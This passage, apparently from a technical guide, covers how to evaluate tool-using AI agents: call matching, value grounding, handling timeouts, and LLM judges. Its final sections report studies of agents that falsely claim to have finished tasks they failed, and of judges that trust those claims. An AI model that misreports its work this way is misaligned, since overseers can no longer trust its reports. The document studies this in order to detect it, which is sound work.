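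A judge may accept a parameter worded differently from the expected one even though the call failed. A person knows that "SF" means San Francisco, but a weather service might not find it, or might find a different city. The value the tool returns is better evidence of whether the call worked than the similarity of the two names.

### Optional parameters

Expected calls often omit parameters that don't matter, such as an internal note on a refund. A program can then require that each expected parameter appears in the agent's call with the right value, and ignore any others. But the ignored parameters may matter. In an example of this check in Pydantic's documentation, the only expected parameter of a refund call is the order number, so the agent could refund any amount and pass.

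The name "subset" can also mislead, because the two libraries use it in opposite ways. In Arora and colleagues' library, the expected parameters must be a subset of the agent's, so the agent may add some, whereas in LangChain's, the agent's parameters must be a subset of the expected ones, so the agent may leave some out. An evaluator who moves a test from Arora and colleagues' library to LangChain's without changing the setting could start accepting refund calls with no amount.

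A program should also fill in default values before it compares calls. Many of the tools in Lee and colleagues' study return lists in pages of five entries unless the call asks for more, so a call without a page limit and one with a limit of 5 are the same request. But an agent that has to search all of a user's payments can't stop after five. It has to set a higher limit or request the further pages, even though the limit is optional in the specification.

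### Where a value came from

Without a reference, code can still ask whether the agent had any basis for the values it used. A parameter is *grounded* if its value appears in the request or in an earlier tool result. A program can check this by keeping a pool of known values:

$G_1 = \text{values in the request}, \qquad G_{t+1} = G_t \cup \text{values}(o_t)$

where $o_t$ is the result of call $t$. The call is grounded if the values of its parameters are all in $G_t$, the pool as it stood before the call. Mohammadi built such a check for the simulated refund desk. The pool begins with the customer's e-mail address and the order number, and each successful call adds the values it returned. Failed calls add nothing, so an agent can't make an invented product code legitimate by trying it once. The program traces identifiers and amounts but not free text, such as the reply or the reason for a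 referral.

When an agent sends several calls in the same message, none of them can use another's result. If it requests the eligibility check and the refund together, the refund amount can't have come from the check, even if the record lists the check first. A program that flattens the run into one list of calls loses track of which calls were sent together. Arora and colleagues therefore keep the calls grouped by message, and their library can report when an agent has sent dependent calls together.

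A grounded value can still be wrong. If an order cost EUR 100 but only EUR 90 is refundable, a refund of EUR 100 is grounded because the order lookup returned that number. Small numbers are especially likely to be grounded by accident, since any long record will probably contain a 1 or a 30. Specifying which field a value must come from lets the rule check correctness as well as origin. For example, the rule can require the refund to equal the amount authorised by the eligibility check.

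The opposite error occurs when the agent calculates a value. An agent that reads "EUR 100" and "10% restocking fee" can correctly work out EUR 90 without any tool having returned that figure. A simple check against the pool of known values would flag it as invented. If the calculation is always the same, code can repeat it. Otherwise, it is reasonable to ask a judge whether the value is correct.

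Lee and colleagues leave grounding entirely to their judge. Under its prompt for one set of tasks, the judge accepts parameters that come from the request, the tools' documentation, earlier code or earlier results. For office tasks, the agent must also have read a document before writing anything derived from it. These rules cover calculated values, which the pool check doesn't, but to apply them the judge has to trace dozens of values through a long record. Code can trace the copied values first and give the judge only those it couldn't find.

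### Four attempts at one refund

The differences between these checks are easiest to see on a single task. A customer wants a refund for order 5120, which cost EUR 100. The item carries a 10% restocking fee, so EUR 90 is due, and the shop's rules require an eligibility check before any refund. The reference has four calls:

```
get_customer(email="omar@example.com")
lookup_order(order_id="5120")
check_eligibility(order_id="5120")
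issue_refund(order_id="5120", amount_eur=90.00)
```

Four agents attempt the task.

| Run | What the agent did | Refund in the database | Completed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Made all four calls, but looked up the order twice | EUR 90 | Yes |
| 2 | Skipped the eligibility check and refunded EUR 90 | EUR 90 | No, it broke the shop's rules |
| 3 | Checked eligibility and refunded EUR 100 | EUR 100 | No, it paid too much |
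| 4 | Made all four calls, but the refund call returned an error | None | No, the customer got nothing |

The next table applies four checks to them. "Names only" requires each expected function to appear in the run, and "names with parameters" also requires the expected values. Both allow extra calls and any order. The final-state check requires exactly one refund, of EUR 90.

| Check | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
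|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical sequence | **Reject (wrong)** | Reject | Reject | **Accept (wrong)** |
| Names only | Accept | Reject | **Accept (wrong)** | **Accept (wrong)** |
| Names with parameters | Accept | Reject | Reject | **Accept (wrong)** |
| Final state | Accept | **Accept (wrong)** | Reject | Reject |

No single check judges all four runs correctly. The identical-sequence check rejects the only run that succeeded and accepts run 4, in which no money moved, even though it looks the strictest. The other two call checks also accept run 4, because all three look only at what the agent requested, not at what happened. The final-state check can't distinguish run 2 from run 1 because both leave the same refund in the database.

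The last two checks make different mistakes, so requiring both gives the right verdict on all of these runs. However, an agent that issues the refund before checking eligibility would still pass, because it makes all the expected calls and leaves the right final state. To catch this error, the evaluation must also require the expected calls to appear in order, while allowing extra calls.

An evaluator without access to the database could discard failed calls before matching, which would also reject run 4. This method relies on an accurate tool response, while the final state shows directly whether the refund exists.

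Whether run 2 succeeded depends on the shop's rules. If the eligibility check were only a convenience, run 2 would count as a success. The final-state check would then be right about all four runs, and the three call checks would each reject a successful run.

Scores based on calls don't help here. The table below compares calls by both name and parameters, and matches each expected call with at most one of the agent's calls.

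| Run | Completed? | Call precision | Call recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 89% |
| 2 | No | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 86% |
| 3 | No | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 75% |
| 4 | No | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 100% |

In the highest-scoring run, the customer received nothing. No F1 cut-off would accept run 1 and reject run 4. Arora and colleagues likewise say they use their own scores to diagnose how an agent worked, not to establish that it succeeded.

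Scoring the parameters separately can make a serious error look small. *Agent WARPP* (2025), a study of agents that follow set workflows, calculates precision and recall from the tool names and reports the share of parameters that were correct. By that method, run 3 has perfect precision and recall and four of its five parameters are correct, even though the wrong one is the amount of money.

Run 1 also shows why a judge prompt should mention repeated lookups. The prompt by Lee and colleagues forbids redundant calls that fetch the same data but accepts minor inefficiencies, so a judge could reasonably accept or reject a repeated lookup. ADK separately reports how many tool calls an agent made, but never fails a run because of that number.

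### A rule checker for the refund desk

An evaluator has to write a new reference for every order because each reference describes only one task, whereas rules about the procedure apply to all orders. Mohammadi wrote eight such rules for the simulated refund desk, and a program checks them in a single pass through the run.

| Rule | What the program flags |
|---|---|
| 1 | A traced parameter whose value isn't in the request or an earlier successful result |
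| 2 | An eligibility check on an order the agent never looked up |
| 3 | A refund without an eligibility check that came back positive |
| 4 | A refund that differs from the authorised amount by a cent or more |
| 5 | A refund on an order that belongs to somebody other than the verified customer |
| 6 | A refund on an order that already has one |
| 7 | No reply, several replies, or a reply before the last step |
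| 8 | Neither a refund nor a referral to a colleague |

On the four runs above, the rules would pass run 1, flag run 2 under rule 3 and flag run 3 under rule 4. They would probably pass run 4, because rule 8 checks only that a refund call was made, not that it succeeded. This gap didn't affect Mohammadi's results, because he checked the outcome of each real agent run separately and no call failed in any of them.

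On the 300 faulty runs, the program caught every fault of four types and none of the other two.

| Type of fault | Caught by the eight rules | Caught by the 14B judge that checked every step |
|---|---|---|
| Invented parameter | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Skipped check | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Ignored result | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Early stop | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Wrong tool | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
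| Invented promise | 0 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

The program flagged none of the wrong-tool runs because the agent's error there is that it never reads the refund policy, and no rule requires it to. It flagged none of the runs with invented promises because those promises appear only in the text of the reply, which no rule examines. It also flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but this is weak evidence that it avoids false alarms, because the script that produced those runs follows the rules by design.

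The program takes almost no time, while the judge needed about ten seconds per run on a workstation. Using both would have caught 259 of the 300 faults, only two more than the judge alone. The rules have the advantage of giving consistent verdicts, whereas the judge's may change with the model or the software that runs it.

The first gap looks easy to close with another rule. Mohammadi wrote a ninth rule that requires the full procedure in order: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for that item, check eligibility, make one refund or referral, and reply. It caught all 50 wrong-tool faults and still flagged no clean runs.

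Then he applied it to runs in which a language model was the agent. The eight rules had passed 47 of these, all of which ended in the right refund or referral. The ninth rule flagged 27 of them. In 25 runs the agent referred the case more than once, in 17 it referred the case without checking eligibility, and in 2 it looked up the customer twice. (Some runs did more than one of these things.)

The rule did so well on the first test because it copies the script that generated the clean runs. It fails for any agent that works slightly differently. Allowing extra calls only partly fixes this, because the rule still flags the 17 runs with no eligibility check.

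The ninth rule gives all 27 cases the same verdict, but some may not be false alarms. A second referral may mean that two colleagues work on the same case, which a shop might well want to prevent. Looking up a customer twice does no harm. The missing eligibility checks are harder to assess. The written procedure requires a check before any money moves, and a referral moves none. But it also says to refer customers who aren't eligible, and the agent may not have established that they weren't.

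Separate rules would be more useful. One could require the agent to read the policy before a refund, and another could limit it to one referral per case. Each would state something the shop cares about, and the evaluator could drop one without losing the other. Mohammadi didn't test such rules. An evaluator should try any rules on real agent runs, because a perfect result on scripted runs did not predict the 27.

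### What to put in code and what to ask the judge

For API calls, the split between exact conditions and questions of meaning works out like this:

| Check | In code | In the judge's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Required parameters, types, permitted values | Always | Never |
| Presence and order of calls | When there is a reference or a written rule | When there is neither |
| Identifiers, amounts, dates | After normalisation | Only if the right value depends on interpreting the request |
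| Free text | When a short list covers the good answers | Otherwise |
| Origin of a value | When the agent copied it or used a known formula | When the agent derived it in some other way |
| Extra calls | When they changed something the task should leave alone | When it is unclear whether the user wanted the change |
| Whether a call took effect | From its result and the final state | Never |

*TRAJECT-Bench* (2025), another tool-use benchmark, divides the checking of sequences in much the same way. Code checks whether the required tools appear in the right order and whether their inputs are valid, and an LLM judge scores the trajectory only when there is no reference.

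Evaluators sometimes give a judge questions that code could answer. ADK has an LLM judge for tool use, with two sample criteria: the agent finds a location's coordinates before it requests the weather, and it uses coordinates derived from the user's location. Code can check the first from the order of the calls. For the second, it can compare the coordinates in the weather call with those the previous tool returned, though a judge may still be needed to confirm that the agent looked up the right place. ADK asks the judge several times and takes the majority answer, which adds cost even when code could do the check.

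When a parameter does need a language model, the judge can answer a narrow question about that parameter instead of reviewing the whole run. For the reason in a referral, the prompt might be:

```
A support agent passed a refund case to a colleague.

REQUEST
{request}

RESULTS THE AGENT HAD SEEN
{earlier_results}

EXPECTED REASON
{expected_reason}

AGENT'S REASON
{agent_reason}

Does the agent's reason name the same obstacle to a refund as
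the expected reason? Ignore differences in wording and length.
Answer "no" if it contradicts the results above.

EVIDENCE: the words that settle it
FINDING: yes, no or unclear
```

The judge doesn't see the agent's final reply, so a confident message to the customer can't influence the finding.

The code check and the judge will sometimes disagree, for example when the judge marks a run complete but the database has no refund. Arora and colleagues' library keeps the verified outcome and records the disagreement. The code check may also be the one at fault. In run 1, a check that required an identical sequence of calls would wrongly fail the run because of the second lookup, which a judge could correctly accept.

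## Handling timeouts, invalid actions and unfinished runs

Many runs don't end with a final reply from the agent. A payment service may stop responding, the agent may call a function that doesn't exist, or the time may run out halfway through. These events can leave similar traces in a log, although only some are the agent's fault. An evaluator who scores them all alike will either blame agents for network faults or excuse the agents' own mistakes.

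### Five events that look alike

If the log of a refund run ends with "Request timed out", you can't tell from that message alone whether the request went to the payment service, the language model that drives the agent, or the judge.

| Event | Usually the fault of | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool or the network times out | The service or the network | The same call works when repeated, or other runs failed at the same moment |
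| The agent sends a malformed or undefined action | The agent | The raw text of the agent's reply |
| The run reaches its step or time limit | The agent, or the evaluator if the limit is too tight | The step count or running time, compared with a known solution |
| The agent stops early | The agent | A final reply with time to spare and required calls missing |
| The judge's own call fails | The evaluator | A finished run with no readable verdict |

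An agent's software can mislabel a timeout as an invalid action. The software sends a request to a language model and searches the reply for a tool call. If the connection drops, the reply may be empty, and the software may report that it found no valid action. It would report the same thing if the model had misspelled a function name, so the log has to include the raw reply to distinguish the two cases.

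A timeout also doesn't show whether a call took effect, which can only be determined from the final state. If `issue_refund` times out, the service may have paid the customer before the connection dropped, and an agent that repeats the call could pay twice.

Sometimes the evaluation harness, Anthropic's term for the software that runs an evaluation from start to finish, fails before the agent has done anything. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, lists three such cases: the terminal session doesn't start, the container (the isolated environment for the run) takes too long to start, or the agent's software won't install. These failures can be common. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which tests agents on very long software projects, examined 746 failed runs and found 141 in which the agent took no steps. Another 79 left too little evidence to explain the failure, so nearly three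 in ten of the failed runs couldn't confidently be blamed on the agent.

For runs that did start, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which draws tasks from many agent benchmarks, lists signs that the agent ran out of time. These include a timeout exception in the log, a running time within about 5% of the limit, and a last message that breaks off with something like "let me run...". Any one sign is enough for the timeout label. This rule is loose, since it also matches an agent that finished its work with 3% of its time left, and a timeout exception can come from a tool. The instructions sensibly allow a second label, because a run that hit the limit may also contain a wrong answer.

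Early stops are harder to find because they leave no error message. In Mohammadi's refund desk, the 13 early stops by a real agent all came in cases that it should have referred to a colleague, including all 10 orders that already had a refund. An LLM judge may flag such a run but misidentify the fault. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged 48 artificial early stops but labelled only 14 correctly. It labelled 17 as invented promises and 11 as skipped checks. A rule that looks for a missing refund or referral counts early stops more reliably.

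Doing nothing can also be correct. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes 175 cases in which the agent should change nothing, but only after it has looked up the reason. The ten combinations of model and agent software tested passed between 34% and 73% of these cases. The final state is the same whether or not the agent did the required lookups, so the code has to check for them.

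### The instruction to ignore timeouts

The judge prompt in *CoEvolve*, which screens invented practice tasks, ends with a note telling the judge to "Ignore all Connection timeout or No valid action", on the grounds that the second message is very likely a timeout as well. That would be true if the software reports an invalid action whenever a model's reply fails to arrive. But the model may also have replied without giving a valid action. Another prompt in the paper, for exploring an environment, tells the model to use the right format, avoid undefined actions and put a valid action between tags. A model that ignored these instructions could trigger the same message.

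The earlier file task, where the agent has to copy a file with `cp`, shows most clearly how well the note's strict rule on the correct API, parameters and result limits the damage.

| What happens | Verdict under the note | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| `cp` times out, and the agent repeats it successfully | Success | Yes |
| The agent twice requests `copy_file`, which doesn't exist, then uses `cp` | Success | Yes, but the two errors disappear from the results |
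| The agent requests only `copy_file` | Failure, because it never called the correct API | Yes |
| `cp` times out, no copy exists, and the run ends | Uncertain | It should not count as a success |

In the first case, the note keeps the judge from failing a sound run because of a network fault. In the third, the rule about the correct API keeps the judge from overlooking the agent's error because of the note. That rule doesn't catch the fourth case, because the agent called the right function with the right parameters. The judge could still reject the run for its missing result, but the environment's last response is a timeout message, which the judge has been told to ignore, so it may assume that the copy exists.

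The note also conflicts with the prompt's fifth criterion, which is whether critical errors or invalid code prevented the task from running. A judge can't look for invalid code while ignoring every report of it.

When screening practice tasks, it would be safer to run an interrupted task again than to ask the judge to guess. In a benchmark, where a wrong acceptance raises an agent's score, an evaluator could replace the note with something like this:

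A timeout message does not show whether the call took effect, so the judge should look for later evidence, such as a successful repeat of the call or a change in the environment.

If the log reports an invalid action, read the agent's own text.
It is the agent's mistake if the text contains no usable call.

Disregard either event if the agent went on to meet the
condition. If the evidence does not settle whether it did,
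answer "unclear".
```

*CoEvolve* applies a much stricter rule when it trains an agent. A run that exceeds 30 steps in AppWorld or BFCL, or 15 in two other environments, counts as a failure and earns no reward. The limit of 30 looks generous for the tasks shown in the paper, as the solution to the AppWorld example takes 11 steps. A strict limit also gives the agent a reason to avoid unnecessary steps. However, the rule applies regardless of why the run went over the limit. If a call that times out still counts as a step, an agent with a bad connection gets fewer useful steps, and training penalises it for that.

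### Time limits and what they measure

Other evaluations also count reaching a limit against the agent. BFCL marks a run as incorrect if its software has to force the agent to stop, and *TerminalWorld* fails an agent that reaches the time limit without a correct answer. This is fair if speed is part of the task, but the score then depends on the limit as well as the agent.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often timeouts caused failures in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They first set aside the runs that had failed for reasons such as crashed containers or login errors, which made up about 27% of the total. More than half of the remaining failures were timeouts. The share varied by agent program, from 18% with Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code.

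Some agents were then given up to 32 times the normal time limit. Under the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in OpenAI's Codex program than in Terminus-2, a simpler one. Most of that gap closed with more time, so most of Codex's advantage had been speed. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

A timed-out run can still have completed its task, for example if the agent did everything required and then spent its remaining time on checks. Buchanan and colleagues graded timed-out runs on the state the agent left behind, and 11.8% passed. Code that inspects the final state can detect that the task was completed, while a judge that sees only a truncated last message will probably reject the run.

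Some time limits are too short for any agent to meet. The team that repaired Terminal-Bench raised such limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests needed. Memory limits need similar room. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), an engineering post by Anthropic, reports that allowing three times the specified resources cut infrastructure errors on Terminal-Bench from 5.8% to 2.1%, with no clear effect on the score. Other faults in the set-up can lower an agent's score by several points. Buchanan and colleagues describe an earlier audit by the developer Z.ai, which fixed problems such as a missing system package that crashed the agent. These fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

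| Evaluation | Failure outside the agent's control | Agent runs out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and colleagues | Excluded from the analysis of failures | Graded on the state it left |
| *TerminalWorld* | Success rate given with and without these runs | Failure, unless the answer is correct |
| *InfraBench* | Retried without a score if it happens during setup | Graded on the state it left |
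| Lin and colleagues | Left unscored and reported as missing coverage | Failure if the agent caused it |

*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on work such as network repairs, gives agents no second attempt if they break their own environment. If an agent disables a network connection, the checks that depend on it fail. If the damage stops the checks from running at all, the run scores zero and the results list it as uncovered. Without this rule, a failing agent could get another attempt by crashing the machine.

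### Replacing unreliable tools

An evaluator can also try to prevent outages, which became a serious problem within months for ToolBench, a 2023 benchmark built on thousands of live web APIs. In *StableToolBench* (2024), Guo and colleagues tested those APIs and found that only 44.4% of calls worked. About a quarter of all calls failed because of the evaluator's own errors in processing the APIs' documentation, not because of outages.

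The failures were sorted by keyword, so a message containing "timed out" counted as a connection problem and one containing "parameter" as a change in the API. The second rule may misclassify errors, because the message may only mean that the caller passed a wrong parameter. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the test calls, so its mistakes may have caused some of these errors.

Their replacement server first checks for a stored response to the same call. If there is none, it calls the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo generates a plausible response from the documentation and up to five real examples. Switching off half of the working tools had lowered scores considerably with the live APIs, but it barely changed them with the new server. GPT-4 Turbo's best method, for instance, scored 73.2% before and 74.2% after.

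However, the simulator may hide agents' errors because its prompt requires it to leave the error field empty and return useful content. An agent that passes a nonsensical parameter may therefore get a convincing result when the real API would have returned an error.

*StableToolBench* also changed what happens when the judge is unsure. ToolBench had settled such cases at random, while the new score gives partial credit. According to both the paper and the project page, "Solved", "Unsolved" and "Unsure" earn 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively, so a failed answer would earn more than an uncertain one. This is almost certainly a slip in the order, with the 0.5 meant for "Unsure". Under the printed rule, every answer earns at least 0.5 unless the judge is unsure about it. If $u$ is the share of unsure verdicts, the score can't be lower than

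$0.5 \times (1 - u)$

One agent scored 25.2% on a group of tasks, which would require the judge to label nearly half of its answers "Unsure". When the same team tested ToolBench's older judge, it labeled only 10 to 21 of 200 answers "Unsure". Anyone who copies the rule needs to know which label earns the half point. With 50 solved, 40 unsolved and 10 unsure answers, the score is 55% if "Unsure" earns it and 70% if "Unsolved" does.

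### When the judge's call fails

A failed judge call contains no information about the agent, so it shouldn't count as a verdict. Mohammadi's code counts an unreadable answer as a clean run, although it also records an error. Evaluators who reuse the code should change this default. Otherwise, in a majority vote of three, one unreadable answer and one mistaken acceptance would outvote a correct rejection. If 10 of 200 answers were unreadable and all counted as acceptances, they could raise an agent's success rate by up to five percentage points.

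His later experiments handled failures better. The software retried failed calls, and it stored and counted answers it couldn't parse. These need separate counts because a failed call points to a problem with the connection or the service, while an unparseable answer points to one with the prompt or the model.

Repeating a failed judge call is safe as long as the judge has no tools that change the environment. After two or three failed attempts, the run should go to another judge or a person. Leaving the run out would bias the results if the failures have a pattern. For example, some models reject requests with hundreds of screenshots, so the missing verdicts would mostly be for the longest runs.

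### What 30 timeouts do to a success rate

Suppose 120 of an agent's 200 runs succeed, 50 fail and 30 time out. Its success rate depends on how the evaluator treats the 30 timeouts.

| Treatment of the 30 timeouts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 120 / 200 | 60% |
| Let a lenient judge pass 12 of them | 132 / 200 | 66% |
| Give each half a point | 135 / 200 | 67.5% |
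| Exclude them | 120 / 170 | 70.6% |
| Count them as successes | 150 / 200 | 75% |

If nobody knows how the 30 runs turned out, all that follows is that the true success rate $p$ lies within

$\dfrac{S}{N} \le p \le \dfrac{S + U}{N}$

where $S$ is the number of known successes, $U$ the number of undetermined runs and $N$ the total. Here the range is 60% to 75%. Excluding the timeouts assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the other runs, which is unlikely if long and difficult tasks time out more often. If they passed at the rate Buchanan and colleagues found, three or four would count as successes and the result would be about 62%.

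The choice can also change which agent scores higher. Suppose a second agent succeeds in 128 runs, fails in 66 and times out in 6. It leads 64% to 60% if timeouts count as failures, but trails 66.0% to 70.6% if the evaluator excludes them.

The evaluator needs a third label, "undetermined", for runs where the evidence doesn't show whether the agent completed the task. It shouldn't apply this label to every run that ends abnormally. An agent that reaches a reasonable limit without completing the task has failed, and so has one that never produces a valid action.

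Evaluators can repeat runs that failed because of an outside cause, under a rule fixed before the evaluation starts. Each repeat should begin in a fresh environment, and every agent should get the same maximum number of repeats. In a live service, evaluators have to check the final state before repeating a run. Lin and colleagues retry connection errors a limited number of times but never automatically repeat an action with consequences, such as a refund.

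The evaluator must decide whether to repeat a run based on its log, not on the verdict. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and some of its runs contain harmless network errors. If the evaluator repeats only the failed runs with such errors, the agent gets a second attempt at those tasks, and its success rate on the affected runs rises from 50% to 75%.

Applied to the 30 timeouts, the procedure might go as follows. The logs show that 18 runs reached the time limit with no outside fault, and that a network outage interrupted the other 12. Code finds that 2 of the 18 had completed the task, so the other 16 are failures. The evaluator repeats the 12 interrupted runs, and 7 succeed, 3 fail and 2 hit another outage. The report would then read:

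```
Runs planned                          200
Success                               129
Failure                                69
  of which at the time limit           16
Undetermined                            2
Repeated because of an outage          12
Unreadable judge answers                0

Success rate, decided runs     129 of 198 = 65.2%
Possible range, all runs       64.5% to 65.5%
```

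The range has narrowed from 15 percentage points to 1. It accounts only for uncertainty from the missing outcomes, so any wrong verdicts among the 198 decided runs add more.

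## How judges come to accept failed runs

Some verdicts will be wrong even after the evaluator has handled the timeouts and every run has a readable verdict. Judges accept failed runs for four main reasons, each with its own remedy.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge trusts the agent's account | The agent writes that it applied a search filter, but no filter is active | Compare each claim with tool results and changes in the environment |
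| The judge misses a detail of the instruction | The user wanted to buy cereal, but the agent only put it in the cart | Ask about each requirement separately |
| The judge misses a connection between turns | A customer mentions a dairy allergy when there is already a dairy drink in her order | Show the judge how the order changed from turn to turn |
| The judge notices a defect that the scoring form cannot record | A note about a faulty order confirmation ends up under "brand voice" | Add the missing categories and let them affect the verdict |

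### Trusting the agent's account

Lù and colleagues reviewed the errors a GPT-4o judge made on their web-agent runs. In one task on an office IT platform, the user wanted a search filter that included a particular ID. The agent tried several times and failed, then wrote in its reasoning that it had applied the filter. The judge repeated this claim in its explanation and passed the run. The judge that accepted the wrong product page made the same kind of error.

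In a false success, the agent claims to have completed a task that it failed, so these runs are a good test of whether judges consider more than what the agent writes. Advani collected 9,876 tau2-bench runs by eight models, of which 1,730 had failed. A program sorted the failures by the agent's last message.

| Last message | Label | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a completed action and admits no failure | False success | 616 |
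| Admits failure, asks whether to proceed or hands the customer over, and claims no completed action | Honest failure | 753 |
| Does both or neither | Ambiguous | 361 |

A human reader agreed with the program on 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs with one of the first two labels. The share of false successes among a model's failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but it often reasoned that an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

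Five judge models then rated a set of runs that included about 95 false successes and 105 true ones. For each run, the judge decided whether the agent had completed the task and gave a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Advani combined the two into a suspicion score $s$, which is $c$ if the judge rejected the run and $1 - c$ if it accepted it.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well such a score separates two groups. Pick one false success and one true success at random. AUROC is the probability that the false success has the higher suspicion score, with a tie counting as half:

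$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{false}} > s_{\text{true}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{false}} = s_{\text{true}})$

A perfect judge scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. The measure doesn't require a cut-off between acceptance and rejection.

| Judge | Whole run | No closing message | Checklist | Only requests and tool data | Turn by turn | With task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
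| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | not tested |

No combination reached 0.65. Removing the agent's closing message improved four of the five judges, but by less than 0.08, so the message explains only part of the problem.

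The last column comes from adding the benchmark's own specification, including the expected actions, to the whole-run prompt. This helped Sonnet (0.576 to 0.632) and GPT-4o a little and made no difference to Llama. Advani concludes that judges have the information but don't use it, based on comparing Sonnet's 0.632 with its best result, 0.640, rather than with its whole-run score.

The judges were also much more suspicious of failed runs when the agent admitted failure than when it claimed success, by around 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is reasonable to be surer that a run failed when the agent admits it, but a gap this large suggests that the agent's wording strongly influenced the verdict.

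### Text classifiers as an alternative

Advani's alternative is a classifier that learns which words and word pairs are typical of false successes. Two versions of it and a small neural network reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks that weren't in the training data. One classification takes about a millisecond, compared with four seconds for a judge call.

The headline comparison is more dramatic. If staff can review 10% of all runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But the two figures come from test sets with very different shares of false successes. If a method flags a share $f$ of the runs, a share $a$ of those flags is correct, and it finds a share $b$ of all false successes, then the share of false successes in the test set must be

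$\pi = \dfrac{a f}{b}$

For the classifier, this gives 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72, so about 7% of runs are false successes. For the judge, it gives 0.58 × 0.10 / 0.13, or about 45%. At that rate, even a perfect judge that flags 10 of every 100 runs can find at most 22% of the false successes. The judge's 13% is still poor, since random flags would find 10%. AUROC is the fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the mix of runs, and the classifier still does clearly better, at 0.83 against 0.64.

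The classifier's score may partly reflect how Advani labelled the runs. The program selected runs as false successes only if they contained a claim of completion and no admission of failure. True successes can end in any way, including with a correct refusal. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising the phrases used for labelling.

Advani ran two controls to check whether the classifier depends only on the labelling phrases. Removing its 30 most important words and phrases lowered its AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939. Training it on everything except the closing message gave an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone. These results show that it doesn't depend only on those phrases. But both controls divided the runs at random, so the same tasks could appear in both training and testing, and the classifier may have learned which tasks agents tend to fail.

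It also transfers poorly between domains. When Advani trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest version back to 0.83. A new service therefore needs a few hundred runs whose outcomes are already known from another source.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that much of the reported success of failure detectors comes from simple patterns, such as failed runs being longer. When failures are rare, most alarms are false, so they recommend using these detectors to decide which runs people review first. At a 10% flag rate, half of the alarms from Advani's classifier were false.

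In a second data set, the label doesn't depend on the agent's wording, because some AppWorld agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Advani selected 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, and in 75.8% of them the agent had written "success".

The judges' test set contained 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, but no successful runs. A judge that correctly rejected all 200 with the same confidence would have scored an AUROC of 0.5, so the best judge's 0.54 on this data is not further evidence that judges miss false successes, although Advani presents it that way. The classifier's 0.95 on AppWorld has the same limitation. It shows that the sequence of calls reveals whether a failed agent will claim success, but not that it reveals whether an agent has succeeded.

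### Newer judges

Advani's judge models date from 2024 and 2025. More recent tests give a mixed picture.

Judges have improved on web tasks. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 292 runs from *AgentRewardBench*. Their AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.93. These scores aren't directly comparable with Advani's results, because the failed runs also included obvious failures. Precision was 77–89%, whereas no judge that Lù and colleagues tested had reached 70%. But recall was only 35–65%, so the newer judges accept fewer failed runs partly because they reject more runs overall, including successful ones.

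LLM judges still have difficulty with customer service tasks. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave four judges 1,240 tau-bench conversations along with the company's policy. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed conversations. GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7%, but it also rejected 79% of the successful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 balanced the two kinds of error best, but it still misjudged about a quarter of each group.

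Li also found that judges accept failed work more often when it comes from stronger agents. Three judges assessed code changes (patches) by 35 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to decide whether a patch solves a real software issue. The judges saw only the issue and the patch. On the same issues, they accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21–26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. This is probably because a strong agent's failures look more like solutions. If so, an unchanged judge will accept a larger share of failures as agents improve.

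Some of these accepted failures may have been good patches that the tests rejected. Another model that saw the tests and the maintainers' solution disputed the test result for 23% of the failures that most judges had accepted. But that share was no higher for strong agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain the pattern.

Asking the same judge again doesn't expose its mistake in accepting a failed run. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, judge each of 2,160 tau2-bench runs twice. The two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time, but the judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that had failed the benchmark's own check.

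### Comparing claims with evidence

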